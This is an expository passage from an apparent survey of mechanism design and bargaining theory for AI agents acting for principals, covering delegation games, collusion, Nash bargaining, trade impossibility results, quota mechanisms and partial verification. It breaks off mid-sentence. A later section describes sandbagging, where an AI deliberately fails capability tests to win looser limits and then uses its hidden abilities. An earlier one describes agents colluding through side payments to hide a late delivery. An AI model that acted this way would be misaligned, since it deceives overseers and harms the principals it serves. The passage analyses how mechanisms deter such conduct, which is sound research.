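### Delegation games

Research on strategic delegation examines what one principal can gain, while *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines how well all the principals do on average. (This is a different Hammond from the one behind the taxation principle.) In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their actions determine both the agents' payoffs and the principals' payoffs.

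In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 from the autobahn, or 3 if both cars take it, and 2 from the beachfront road, or 0 if both take it. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the beachfront road, they would have averaged 4. The ideal average is 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

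Sourbut and colleagues separate control, or whether each agent serves its principal, from cooperation, or whether the agents work well together. They measure alignment and capability for each, on scales from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the share of its attainable range of payoffs that an agent achieves, given what the others do.
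- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the shared goal of raising their average payoff.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond what selfish play would give them. For fully competent cars, it is 0 if they average 3, a half if they average 3.5 and 1 if they average 4.

To measure individual alignment, they first shift and rescale both utility functions so that identical preferences have identical numbers. They then take the distance *m* between the principal's rescaled utility *û* and the agent's *u*:

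$$IA = 1 - \tfrac12\, m(\hat u - u)$$

Under the version of this formula used in their experiments, with all shares from 0% to 100% weighted equally, the manufacturer's faithful agent scores 1, the agent with a bias of −15 scores 0.78, and the agent with a bias of +15 scores 0.63.

Rescaling removes information about how much is at stake for each principal, so Sourbut and colleagues also need a condition on calibration. Agents are well calibrated if their payoffs give the principals the same relative weights as the principals' own payoffs do. Suppose one passenger is on her way to hospital, so everything matters twice as much to her, but her car uses the ordinary numbers. The two ways of splitting up are then equally good by the cars' payoffs, but the passengers' average payoff is 7 if she gets the autobahn and 5 if the other passenger does. The cars may therefore choose the worse split even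 if both are perfectly aligned and cooperative.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose in total:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-IA_i) \;+\; r^*\big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon) + (1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\big] \;+\; R$$

The left side is the difference between the best possible average for the *n* principals and the average they get. The first term on the right is the loss from misalignment, where *m̂*ᵢ is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. In the brackets, *w*₀ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium, *w*ε is the worst average that their individual mistakes could produce, and *w*⋆ is the best average they could achieve. The brackets therefore contain the loss from mistakes and the loss from imperfect collective capability, *CC*. The factor *r*\* converts agents'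 payoffs into principals' payoffs. *R* accounts for poor calibration and is zero if calibration is perfect or the agents all want the same thing.

A second bound covers conflicts that even perfect agents can't resolve. The best possible average falls short of the ideal by at most one minus collective alignment, times a constant that depends on the strength of the preferences. For the two cars, the best possible average is 4 and the ideal is 6.

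None of these measures can guarantee a good result by itself. Sourbut and colleagues proved that even when every agent is competent and perfectly aligned with its principal, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad for welfare as the worst possible outcome. Nearly identical interests don't prevent this either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower figure, and if the figures differ, whoever named the lower one also takes $2 from the other. Both do better when the figures are high, but each gains by going slightly below the other, so the only equilibrium is $2 each. Small mistakes can also compound, so in some games perfectly competent agents would reach the best possible result, while slightly less competent ones might end up close to the worst.

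To test the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser. In another test, with games of up to 10,000 outcomes, alignment was much easier to estimate from limited data than capability, because judging capability requires knowing how much better an agent could have done. These tests support the mathematics, but random payoffs have little of the structure of a real negotiation, and no language models took part.

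The average also doesn't show who gains. In the single-offer negotiation, the manufacturer loses one point for every point the supplier gets above 30%. Replacing an agent biased by +15 with one biased by −15 therefore gains the manufacturer 60 points but leaves the average unchanged. A principal choosing an agent and a regulator concerned with total welfare can reasonably want different things.

Sourbut and colleagues assume one agent per principal. An agent acting for several principals raises further problems, discussed later with the limits of the revelation principle.

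### When the agents share an interest

Two agents can both want a deal that neither principal wants. Suppose both firms' agents get credit for every negotiation that ends in a deal. Overnight delivery of the parts would cost the supplier $12,000 and be worth $9,600 to a patient manufacturer. At a price of $11,000, the supplier loses $1,000 and the manufacturer loses $1,400, but both agents prefer this deal to none. This can happen without a secret plan between the agents, and better cooperation would only help them close more such deals.

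Collusion in the strict sense involves a side agreement. Suppose a marketplace fines a supplier's agent $1,000 for a late delivery and pays the buyer's agent $200 for reporting it. Both agents gain if the supplier's agent pays the buyer's agent between $200 and $1,000 to keep quiet. The marketplace can prevent this by raising the reward to $1,000. If half of any bribe is lost in the transfer, a reward of $500 is enough.

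In papers of 1997 and 2000, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied an obstacle to collusion that exists even when side agreements are binding. Each colluder has private information and may lie to its partner to get a larger share of the proceeds. The side agreement must therefore be incentive compatible too, which limits what the colluders can achieve. Laffont and Martimort proved a counterpart to the revelation principle for this setting, showing that whatever a designer can achieve when agents collude, it can also achieve with rules that leave them nothing to gain from colluding.

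How much the designer loses by deterring collusion depends on whether the agents' types are related. If the types are independent, the designer may lose nothing, unless the rules have to treat both agents identically. If they are correlated, the designer would normally use each agent's report to check the other's, and collusion undermines this check. Two AI agents built on the same model and looking at the same documents are likely to have correlated types. They may also guess each other's private information more easily than two strangers would, which would remove some of the difficulty in colluding that the designer relies on.

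### Competition among imperfect agents

A principal may do well even when none of her agents is trustworthy, if the agents have different faults and compete. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI systems before making a decision, where each system has its own preferences about what she does. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, as a company does when it deploys a fixed model. The user sees these rules, questions the systems and acts on what she has learned.

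Their central condition is that some weighted average of the systems' preferences comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff, between 0 and 1, from action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be system *i*'s payoff. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

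Geometrically, the user's preferences must lie within ε of the convex hull of the systems' preferences (the set of all their weighted averages), allowing for the constant.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each make one drug, and each company's system values each drug by how well it treats the patient but adds a bonus of 0.3 for the company's own drug. Averaged across the three systems, every drug gets a bonus of 0.1, so the biases cancel and ε is zero. If there is also a fourth drug with no sponsor, the average favours the other three by 0.1, and the best achievable ε is 0.05.

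Whether opposite biases cancel depends on the form of the losses. Suppose a manufacturer doesn't know what share of orders would suit it and asks two advisers, one biased by +*b* and the other by −*b*. If each adviser's loss is the square of its distance from the share it prefers, the average of their losses differs from the manufacturer's own squared loss only by the constant *b*², and the condition holds exactly. If all losses are proportional to distance, the best achievable ε is *b*/2.

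The main theorem shows that in any equilibrium among the systems, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a single perfectly aligned system would give her. In the doctor's case with the unsponsored drug, she loses at most 0.1. With the proportional losses, the bound on her loss is *b*, which is no better than following one of the biased advisers.

The proof relies on the fact that any system could switch to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. The user's utility is within ε of that average both before and after the switch, so she gains at most 2ε from it.

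This works only if the result of the switch doesn't depend on which system makes it. That condition holds when an aligned system could tell the user enough to find her best action. It also holds if the user evaluates all the systems beforehand and then uses only the best one, and the theorem then requires no assumption about how much an aligned system could tell her.

Consulting several biased systems isn't enough if they don't take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The prosecution's system prefers convictions, the defence's prefers acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each acts as though it were her only source, the prosecution's system reveals nothing, since she would convict anyway. The defence's system calls every innocent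 defendant innocent but also calls half the guilty ones innocent, which makes her just willing to acquit when it does so. The judge averages 5/3 instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were correct.

Collina and colleagues also tested how close a mixture of models can come to someone's preferences. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, they used one prompted model as the "human" and made 100 imperfect copies by rephrasing its prompt. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. For average human film ratings, the reduction was 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single model. On public opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models matched individual respondents more closely than any single model did.

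These results make the condition more plausible but don't establish it. The theorem requires a close match for every action and state, and the average error can be low even when some individual errors are large. In small simulated markets with up to six systems, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second system often helped considerably.

The guarantee assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and that the providers can't change their rules afterwards. It also covers only equilibria in which no system gains by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. If two of the three drug companies coordinate their systems, the guarantee no longer applies to the doctor.

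## When does it pay to misstate one's preferences?

A loyal agent can have good reason to misreport its principal's preferences, even to a neutral arbitrator. Suppose the arbitrator uses John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. Each side reports a utility function, and the arbitrator picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the status quo.

### Hiding an aversion to risk

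Two firms have a dollar to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Firm B's utility is simply the amount it receives. Firm A's utility is the square root of that amount, so it dislikes risk: a certain 25 cents is worth as much to it as an even chance of the whole dollar. If both agents report truthfully and *x* is Firm A's share, the arbitrator solves

$$\max_x \; \sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$$

and gives Firm A 1/3. An equal split wouldn't maximise the product, because moving a cent from Firm A to Firm B would raise Firm B's gain by about 2% and lower Firm A's by only about 1%. But if Firm A's agent also reports a linear utility, the two sides look identical and Firm A gets 1/2.

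Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that this lie is always the best one when there is a single good to divide and the arbitrator rejects reports that show a taste for risk. If *u* and *w* are the reported utilities, the arbitrator chooses the *x* at which

$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = \frac{w'(1-x)}{w(1-x)}$$

A higher left side means a larger share for Firm A. For any permitted report, the left side is at most 1/*x*, which is what a linear report gives. Each agent therefore does best by reporting linear utility, whatever the other reports. They then split the good equally, which the arbitrator could have done without asking for reports.

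With several goods, agents can also lie about which ones their principals want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that the result can still be sensible. Under the Nash bargaining solution and several others, one equilibrium outcome when both sides are free to lie is any allocation they could reach by buying the goods with equal budgets, at market-clearing prices, according to their true preferences.

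In the joint venture from the divide-and-choose example, suppose each firm has $6.50 and the warehouse, trucks and software cost $6, $3 and $4. Firm A buys the warehouse and a sixth of the trucks, Firm B buys the rest, and each gets 65 points. The firms could therefore lie to the arbitrator and still get an efficient division, though Sobel's result doesn't guarantee that they will reach this equilibrium.

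### Splitting the difference

Lying does more damage when neither side knows whether a deal is worthwhile. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who submit sealed offers for one item. In the version that splits the difference, if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c*, in thousands of dollars, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

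If both sides told the truth, every worthwhile deal would go through. But a buyer that values the item at $900 and faces an honest seller gains $270 on average by bidding $600, compared with $202.50 by bidding $900. The lower bid loses some deals but lowers the price of the others.

To find an equilibrium, suppose the buyer expects the seller to ask α + β*c*. A bid of *b* then yields an average gain of

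$$\frac1\beta \int_\alpha^b \left(v - \frac{b+s}{2}\right) ds$$

where *s* is the ask. This is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3 + α/3. By the same reasoning, a seller that expects bids to rise in a straight line with the buyer's value, up to a maximum of *B*, should ask 2*c*/3 + *B*/3. A seller with zero cost asks α, so α = *B*/3. A buyer with a value of 1 bids *B*, so *B* = 2/3 + α/3. The solution is α = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4, which gives

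$$b = \tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}, \qquad s = \tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$$

A buyer with a value of $900 bids $683, and a seller with a cost of $300 asks $450, so they trade at $567. If the value is $600 and the cost $450, the bid is $483 and the ask $550, and they miss a deal worth $150. In general they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. (Whether language models shade their offers like this is a question for the experiments discussed later.)

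The gap *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realise is

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,dd}{\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,dd} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32}$$

or about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

The same rules have other equilibria. Both sides might expect $500 to be the only price anyone will accept, and name it whenever they would gain from trading at that price. They then trade only if the buyer's value is above $500 and the seller's cost is below it, which yields 75% of the possible surplus. A marketplace that posted a price of $500 and asked both sides whether they wanted to trade would also get 75%, and its rule would be strategyproof. However, it would get about nine percentage points less of the surplus than the equilibrium in which both sides shade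 their offers.

### Why no protocol finds every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules could beat that 84% for these values. They also proved that it's generally impossible to reach 100%. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- One seller owns one indivisible item, and there is one buyer.
- Each side knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval.
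- The two intervals overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk neutral, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the item.
- No outsider contributes money.
- Each side can stay out once it knows its own value, so it must expect not to lose by taking part.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's and never otherwise. The last assumption is weaker than individual rationality as defined earlier, because it allows a side to lose in some cases as long as it expects to at least break even on average. The impossibility therefore also holds under individual rationality.

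The proof uses the revelation principle to consider only direct mechanisms in which both sides tell the truth. Let *U*(*v*) be the expected gain of a buyer with value *v*. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount ε could report *v* and gain *U*(*v*) plus ε times the probability that a buyer reporting *v* gets the item. Reporting truthfully must give that buyer at least as much, which sets a lower limit on *U*(*v* + ε). A buyer with value *v* must likewise not gain by reporting *v* + ε, which sets an upper limit. As ε shrinks, the two limits together imply that *U* rises at a rate equal to the probability of trade.

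In the example, if all worthwhile deals go through, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v* and a seller with cost *c* trades with probability 1 − *c*. Their expected gains must be

$$U_B(v) = U_B(0) + \tfrac12 v^2, \qquad U_S(c) = U_S(1) + \tfrac12(1-c)^2$$

The squared terms average 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. But the surplus averages only 1/6, so *U*_B(0) and *U*_S(1) must add up to −1/6. Either the buyer with the lowest value or the seller with the highest cost expects to lose, and will stay out. For other distributions the shortfall is

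$$\int \big(1-F_B(t)\big)\,F_S(t)\,dt$$

where *F*_B and *F*_S are the distribution functions of the buyer's value and the seller's cost. In the example, an outsider would have to put in about $167 per negotiation to make up the difference.

This argument depends on the right to stay out. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that achieve efficiency without a subsidy, but under which some participants expect to lose. If the two sides shared the shortfall equally, a buyer with a value of zero would expect to lose $83, and any buyer with a value below about $408 would rather stay out. But before learning its value, the buyer would expect to gain $83, and so would the seller. Two firms could therefore achieve efficiency without a subsidy, despite the theorem, by committing to such rules before they knew what they would need.

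A platform that runs the negotiation for profit makes things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a profit-maximising broker would allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least $500. This rule realises half of the possible surplus, and the broker keeps half of what is realised.

The impossibility also depends on other assumptions. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. This works because no intermediate costs or values are possible, and even a small chance of them restores the impossibility. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead dropped the assumption about money and supposed that people want the item more when they are richer. They found that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the two sides' utilities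 too strongly.

### Choices without money

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers choices made without payments. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975. Suppose a rule selects one outcome without using chance, at least three outcomes can win, and each party may have any strict ranking of them. If the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning the same party always gets its favourite.

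The arbitrator shortlist is a reasonable rule that can reward misreporting. As a direct mechanism, both sides report their rankings, and the rule selects the first side's favourite among the second side's top three. If the first side's true ranking is *a, b, c, d, e* and the second side's is *b, a, c, d, e*, the rule selects *a*. But if the second side claims that its top three are *b*, *d* and *e*, it gets *b*, its true favourite.

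Menus partly explain why this happens so widely. Under a strategyproof rule, Firm A gets its favourite from a menu that Firm B's report determines. If every outcome is possible, one that both firms rank first must win, so the menu always contains Firm B's favourite. Suppose it also contains another outcome, *y*, but not *z*, and Firm B prefers *z* to *y*. If Firm A ranks *z* first and *y* second, it gets *y*. Firm B would then do better to claim that *z* was its favourite, because *z* would win if both firms reported it as their first choice. Similar arguments rule out every menu except one that contains only Firm B's favourite, which makes Firm B a dictator, and one that contains every outcome, which makes Firm A a dictator.

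Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem is about strategyproof rules, while Myerson and Satterthwaite's covers all incentive compatible ones. The table shows which of the earlier cases meet the theorems' assumptions.

| Negotiation | Myerson–Satterthwaite | Gibbard–Satterthwaite |
|---|---|---|
| One item for money, both values private | Applies if the ranges overlap | Doesn't apply, since everyone prefers a better price |
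| Parts contract | Doesn't apply, since only the buyer has private information | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| One of five arbitrators | Doesn't apply, since there is no money | Applies if any ranking is possible |
| Share of next year's orders | Doesn't apply, since there is no money | Doesn't apply, since each side wants to be close to its ideal |
| Dividing a dollar | Doesn't apply, since a deal is always worthwhile | Doesn't apply, since everyone prefers a larger share |

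Where neither theorem applies, an efficient and truthful rule may exist. For the share of orders, the rule could pick the smaller of the two reported ideals. The side with the smaller ideal gets exactly what it wants, and any change the other side could make by lying would move the result further from its own ideal. Neither side ends up worse off than with no deal.

The proposer may not want such a rule. In the parts contract, the supplier's agent could price each package at cost, and every buyer would choose the one with the largest surplus. But the supplier would earn nothing, so its agent will ask for more, and may then lose surplus that it could have kept under the theorem.

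### A quota on reports

Most contracts cover several issues, which gives negotiators a way around both theorems. Suppose two firms disagree about two clauses. To each firm, winning one clause is worth 2 and winning the other is worth 1, but only that firm knows which is which. If the firms settled each clause separately by asking their agents how much it mattered, both agents would always say "a lot", and a coin toss would have to decide. Each firm would get 1.5 on average.

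Now let each agent mark exactly one clause as important, so that it can exaggerate the importance of one clause only by leaving the other unmarked. If the agents mark different clauses, each firm wins the one its agent marked. If they mark the same clause, a coin toss settles both. When the other agent is equally likely to mark either clause, an honest agent gets 2 half the time and 1.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.75. An agent that marks the clause its firm values less averages 1.25.

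Jackson and Sonnenschein generalised this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005). They take any rule that is efficient on average and apply it to *K* separate decisions of the same kind. Each agent reports a type for every decision, but must report each type as often as its known probability predicts. If a quarter of orders are typically urgent, an agent with 100 orders must call exactly 25 of them urgent.

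The agent then has little to gain from lying. If it could benefit by swapping its reports on two decisions, a different rule would make it better off without hurting anyone else, so the original rule wouldn't have been efficient. When *K* is large, every equilibrium gives both sides almost what they would get from the efficient rule if everyone were honest. An agent can also secure roughly this amount by being as truthful as the quota allows, whatever the others do.

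The quota itself forces some lies, because a firm with 100 orders might have 28 urgent ones rather than the number the quota sets. The share of forced lies is roughly proportional to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions. With two equally likely types, it averages 19% for 4 decisions and 4% for 100. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn found a more refined mechanism for bargaining between a buyer and a seller, with losses that shrink exponentially as *K* grows.

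An agent may also lie more often than it has to. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original paper on this point. Suppose an agent has two urgent orders and one normal one, but a quota requires it to report one urgent, one normal and one patient. It could tell a single lie by calling an urgent order patient, at a cost of $10,000. If treating an urgent order as normal costs $2,000 and treating a normal one as patient costs $3,000, the agent does better to tell those two lies, which cost $5,000 in total. Ball and colleagues proved that with *m* types, an agent never needs to lie more than *m* − 1 times as often as the quota forces it to, so the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

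A quota can also solve the problem when a buyer and a seller trade. In an example from *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016), a seller has four rugs. Each is worth $0 or $8 to the seller and $2 or $10 to the buyer. Both know that each combination of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows the other's value for any particular rug.

| Rug | Cost to seller | Worth to buyer | Surplus from trade |
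|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $2 | None |
| 4 | $8 | $10 | $2 |

With one rug, and all four combinations of low and high values equally likely, any voluntary procedure would lose at least 5% of the surplus on average. With four rugs, a mechanism can require each side to report two low and two high values, carry out the trades that look worthwhile based on those reports, and charge a fixed total of $15. If both sides are truthful, rugs 1, 2 and 4 change hands and each side gains $7. A side that swaps its reports on one low and one high rug gains only $3 on average, and one that misreports all four loses $1.

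### What the quota requires

The mechanism's designer has to know how often each type occurs. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, measured how errors in the designer's estimate of these frequencies affect the outcome. They also derived a guarantee for a finite number of decisions, and no mechanism without payments can improve on it.

Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that types are independent across decisions and between the two sides, and that each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each decision. If a shortage makes all of a manufacturer's orders urgent at once, a quota of 25 urgent orders forces its agent to misreport the other 75. The decisions must also come close enough together for the agents to care about all of them. An agent that places hundreds of similar orders a month can meet these conditions far more easily than one negotiating a single merger.

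By bad luck, a seller may value nearly all of its items so highly that it would lose by honouring the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each side withdraw at the end, but only from the whole package. Withdrawals should be rare when the package covers many decisions.

### Offering bundles

In ordinary negotiations, nobody imposes a quota. Jackson and colleagues found that two sides can do as well without one by exchanging offers, provided that they know the total surplus and can make offers on whole packages.

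The rug seller could offer a menu of two $15 bundles: rugs 1, 2 and 3, or rugs 1, 2 and 4. The seller gains $7 from either. The buyer would lose $1 on the first and gain $7 on the second, so it picks the second, which is the efficient one. *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2018) uses this offer, with prices five times as high, to show how the seller can demand a fixed share of the surplus without knowing which rugs the buyer values.

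More generally, the seller can state its costs, demand a certain gain, and let the buyer choose any set of rugs that provides it. The buyer keeps the rest of the surplus, so it does best by making the total as large as possible. The seller could distort this choice by lying about its costs, but that would only shrink a total that both sides know. Jackson and colleagues proved that when the two sides alternate such offers, they agree at once on an efficient deal in every equilibrium. If each round of delay shrinks the surplus by 5% for both sides, the side that makes the first offer gets about 51% of it.

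This format is also more compact, since 20 rugs require only 21 numbers (a cost for each rug and the demanded gain), while a price list for every combination would have over a million entries.

Pricing the rugs separately doesn't work as well. Suppose a seller has two rugs that cost it nothing, and knows that one is worth $2 to the buyer and the other $10, but not which. It wants half of the $12 surplus, so it asks $3 for each rug. The buyer gains $7 by taking only the better rug and $6 by taking both, so it takes only the better one. In every equilibrium of item-by-item bargaining in this example, the two sides trade at most one rug in the first round.

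Bargainers who know the total surplus almost exactly may still lose some of it to delay. Jackson and colleagues give an example with one item, worth $10 to the buyer, that almost certainly costs the seller $8. In one equilibrium, the seller asks $10, the buyer refuses, and they trade a round later at $9, losing 20% of the surplus. The seller doesn't start at $9 because the buyer would take any unexpected price as proof that the cost was really zero. This kind of equilibrium disappears if the remaining uncertainty is small enough and both sides sometimes make random mistakes, so that an unexpected offer no longer proves much.

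Laboratory evidence supports the basic result. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people bargain over three items, half of which, on average, were worth trading. When people knew the total surplus and could make offers on bundles, they did nearly as well as people who also knew which items to trade. When they had to bargain item by item, knowing the total didn't help, and they reached fewer agreements than people who knew neither the total nor which items to trade. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) also found in experiments that efficient trade was possible despite a good deal of private information.

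In Bochet and colleagues' experiment, better information sometimes made agreement less likely when the surplus was large. People who could see how much there was to share argued over what was fair and held out longer. They also tended to start with single items and turn to bundles only later. Bochet and colleagues advise against this, because an early deal on an easy issue leaves less to trade against the difficult ones.

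## When can truthful reports no longer stand in for every other protocol?

Myerson and Satterthwaite needed to examine only truthful direct mechanisms because, by the revelation principle, these can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of another protocol. But the principle assumes that any party can make any claim without effort or expense, and that a single designer sets the rules and keeps to them. When one of these assumptions fails, a theorist who studies only truthful reports can miss outcomes that other protocols reach.

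### Claims that someone can partly check

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies a party whose possible claims depend on its true type. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) works through the earlier paper's best-known example in full. The example has three types. A can claim to be A or B, B can claim to be B or C, and C can claim only to be C. There are two outcomes, *x* and *y*, and every type prefers *y*. The designer wants to give *x* to A and *y* to B and C.

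Suppose a marketplace grades suppliers by reliability, from A (lowest) to C (highest). Its audits catch a supplier that exaggerates by two grades but not by one. Outcome *y* is a preferred listing, and outcome *x* is an ordinary one.

| True grade | Possible claims | Result if only claim C earns *y* | Result if claims B and C earn *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | *x* | *y*, by claiming B |
| B | B or C | *y*, by claiming C | *y* |
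| C | C | *y* | *y* |

The marketplace gets the outcome it wants by giving the preferred listing, *y*, only to suppliers that claim grade C. An A supplier can't make that claim, but a B supplier can exaggerate by claiming C and get the listing. No truthful rule can achieve this outcome, because it would have to give *y* to anyone who reports B, and the A supplier would then report B.

The example works because A can pass for B, and B for C, but A can't pass for C. If A could, it would also claim to be C, and no rule could deny it the listing. Claims are transitive when anyone who can pass for B can also make every claim B can make. Green and Laffont called this the nested range condition and showed that the revelation principle holds under this condition.

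*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) has a short proof that any rule that accepts or rejects can be replaced by one under which no type gains by misreporting. The new rule gives each reported type the best result that type could have got under the old rule from any claim it could make. If type A can pass for type B, then A can also make every claim that B can, so A's best result under the old rule was at least as good as B's. A therefore gains nothing by reporting B to the new rule.

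Strausz restores the principle differently, by treating the evidence a party must show as part of the outcome. A supplier first states its grade, which nobody checks. If it says B, the marketplace asks it to pass the audit for grade C and gives it the preferred listing. A real B supplier can pass that audit, so it can state its grade honestly, but an A supplier that said B would fail it.

This preserves the principle but saves the designer little work. Kephart (2017) objects in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* that the designer still has to find out which evidence to ask of each type. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proved that when the ordinary principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even with two outcomes and types that all want the same thing, so no known method is fast in every case.

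According to Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, partial checks on the reports of a buyer and a seller may allow efficient trade where it would otherwise be impossible. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes each side can claim any value.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

An AI system can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. The designer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do. A more capable agent can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. The relation "can pass for" is transitive, so the revelation principle holds.

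A "report" here is anything on which the designer bases the agent's later permissions, such as test scores, interviews or behaviour during a trial period. Because the agent acts after reporting, the mechanism must make it best for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation afterwards. This includes deterring the agent from misreporting and then disobeying, for example by deliberately failing a test to get looser limits and then using the abilities it hid.

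Whether the designer gains by asking depends on how the agent's ability relates to its bias. Suppose Holmström's buying agent, which always wants to order *b* more than the right quantity, also has a limit *c*, the largest order it can handle. A designer that knew both numbers would cap orders at the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*. The table applies this rule to two equally likely agents, again with invented figures.

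| | Less capable agent, limit 0.8 | More capable agent, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability comes with less bias | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.9 |
| Ability comes with more bias | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.8 | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 |

When the more capable agent is also less biased, testing lets the designer do as well as if it knew everything about both agents. The more capable agent has no reason to fail deliberately, since failing would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The less capable agent would like the higher cap but can't pass the test.

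When ability comes with more bias, the more capable agent fails the test on purpose to get a cap of 0.8. The designer's average squared error is then 0.049, compared with 0.042 if it could tell the agents apart. The designer can reduce the error to 0.047 by ignoring the test and giving both agents the same cap of about 0.71, which is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for caps like these, a single set of permissions does as well as any scheme based on reports whenever bias rises with ability. If bias rises and then falls as ability increases, the best scheme treats a middle group alike and loosens the cap only for agents that prove they are very capable.

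This model assumes the designer knows how bias varies with ability, which is a strong assumption for a new AI system. The claims may also not be transitive in practice. An agent that has seen some of the questions could score one grade too high but not two, and the marketplace's problem would return.

With several agents, the designer can also ask each one about the others and score the answers. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can then achieve any feasible outcome, provided that the agents have sufficiently distinct beliefs about one another and that rewards are free and unlimited. They present this result as a benchmark and leave collusion to later work.

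### When lying is possible but has a price

Partial verification is an extreme case where each claim is either free or impossible. Often an agent can make a false claim at some cost. In Kephart's example, Pam offers Beth a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept fresh and decent crates, but she can judge only by appearance. A sale is worth $20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make a decent crate look fresh for $10, a rotten one look decent for $10, or a rotten one look fresh for $30.

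If Beth accepts crates that look fresh or decent, Pam will spend $10 to make a rotten crate look decent. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam will disguise decent crates but not rotten ones, because making a rotten crate look fresh costs $30, which is more than the sale is worth. Beth then makes the right decision on every crate, but only because Pam misrepresents the decent ones.

Beth could make honesty work here with a payment, such as a $10 charge for accepting a crate that looks decent. But if selling a rotten crate is worth $35 to Pam because she avoids the cost of dumping it, no set of payments makes honest presentation work. Accepting only fresh-looking crates, for a fee of between $5 and $10, still works.

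Kephart worked out when such cases can't arise. Let *c*(*a*, *b*) be what type *a* pays to pass for type *b*. When the designer can use payments, the revelation principle holds if

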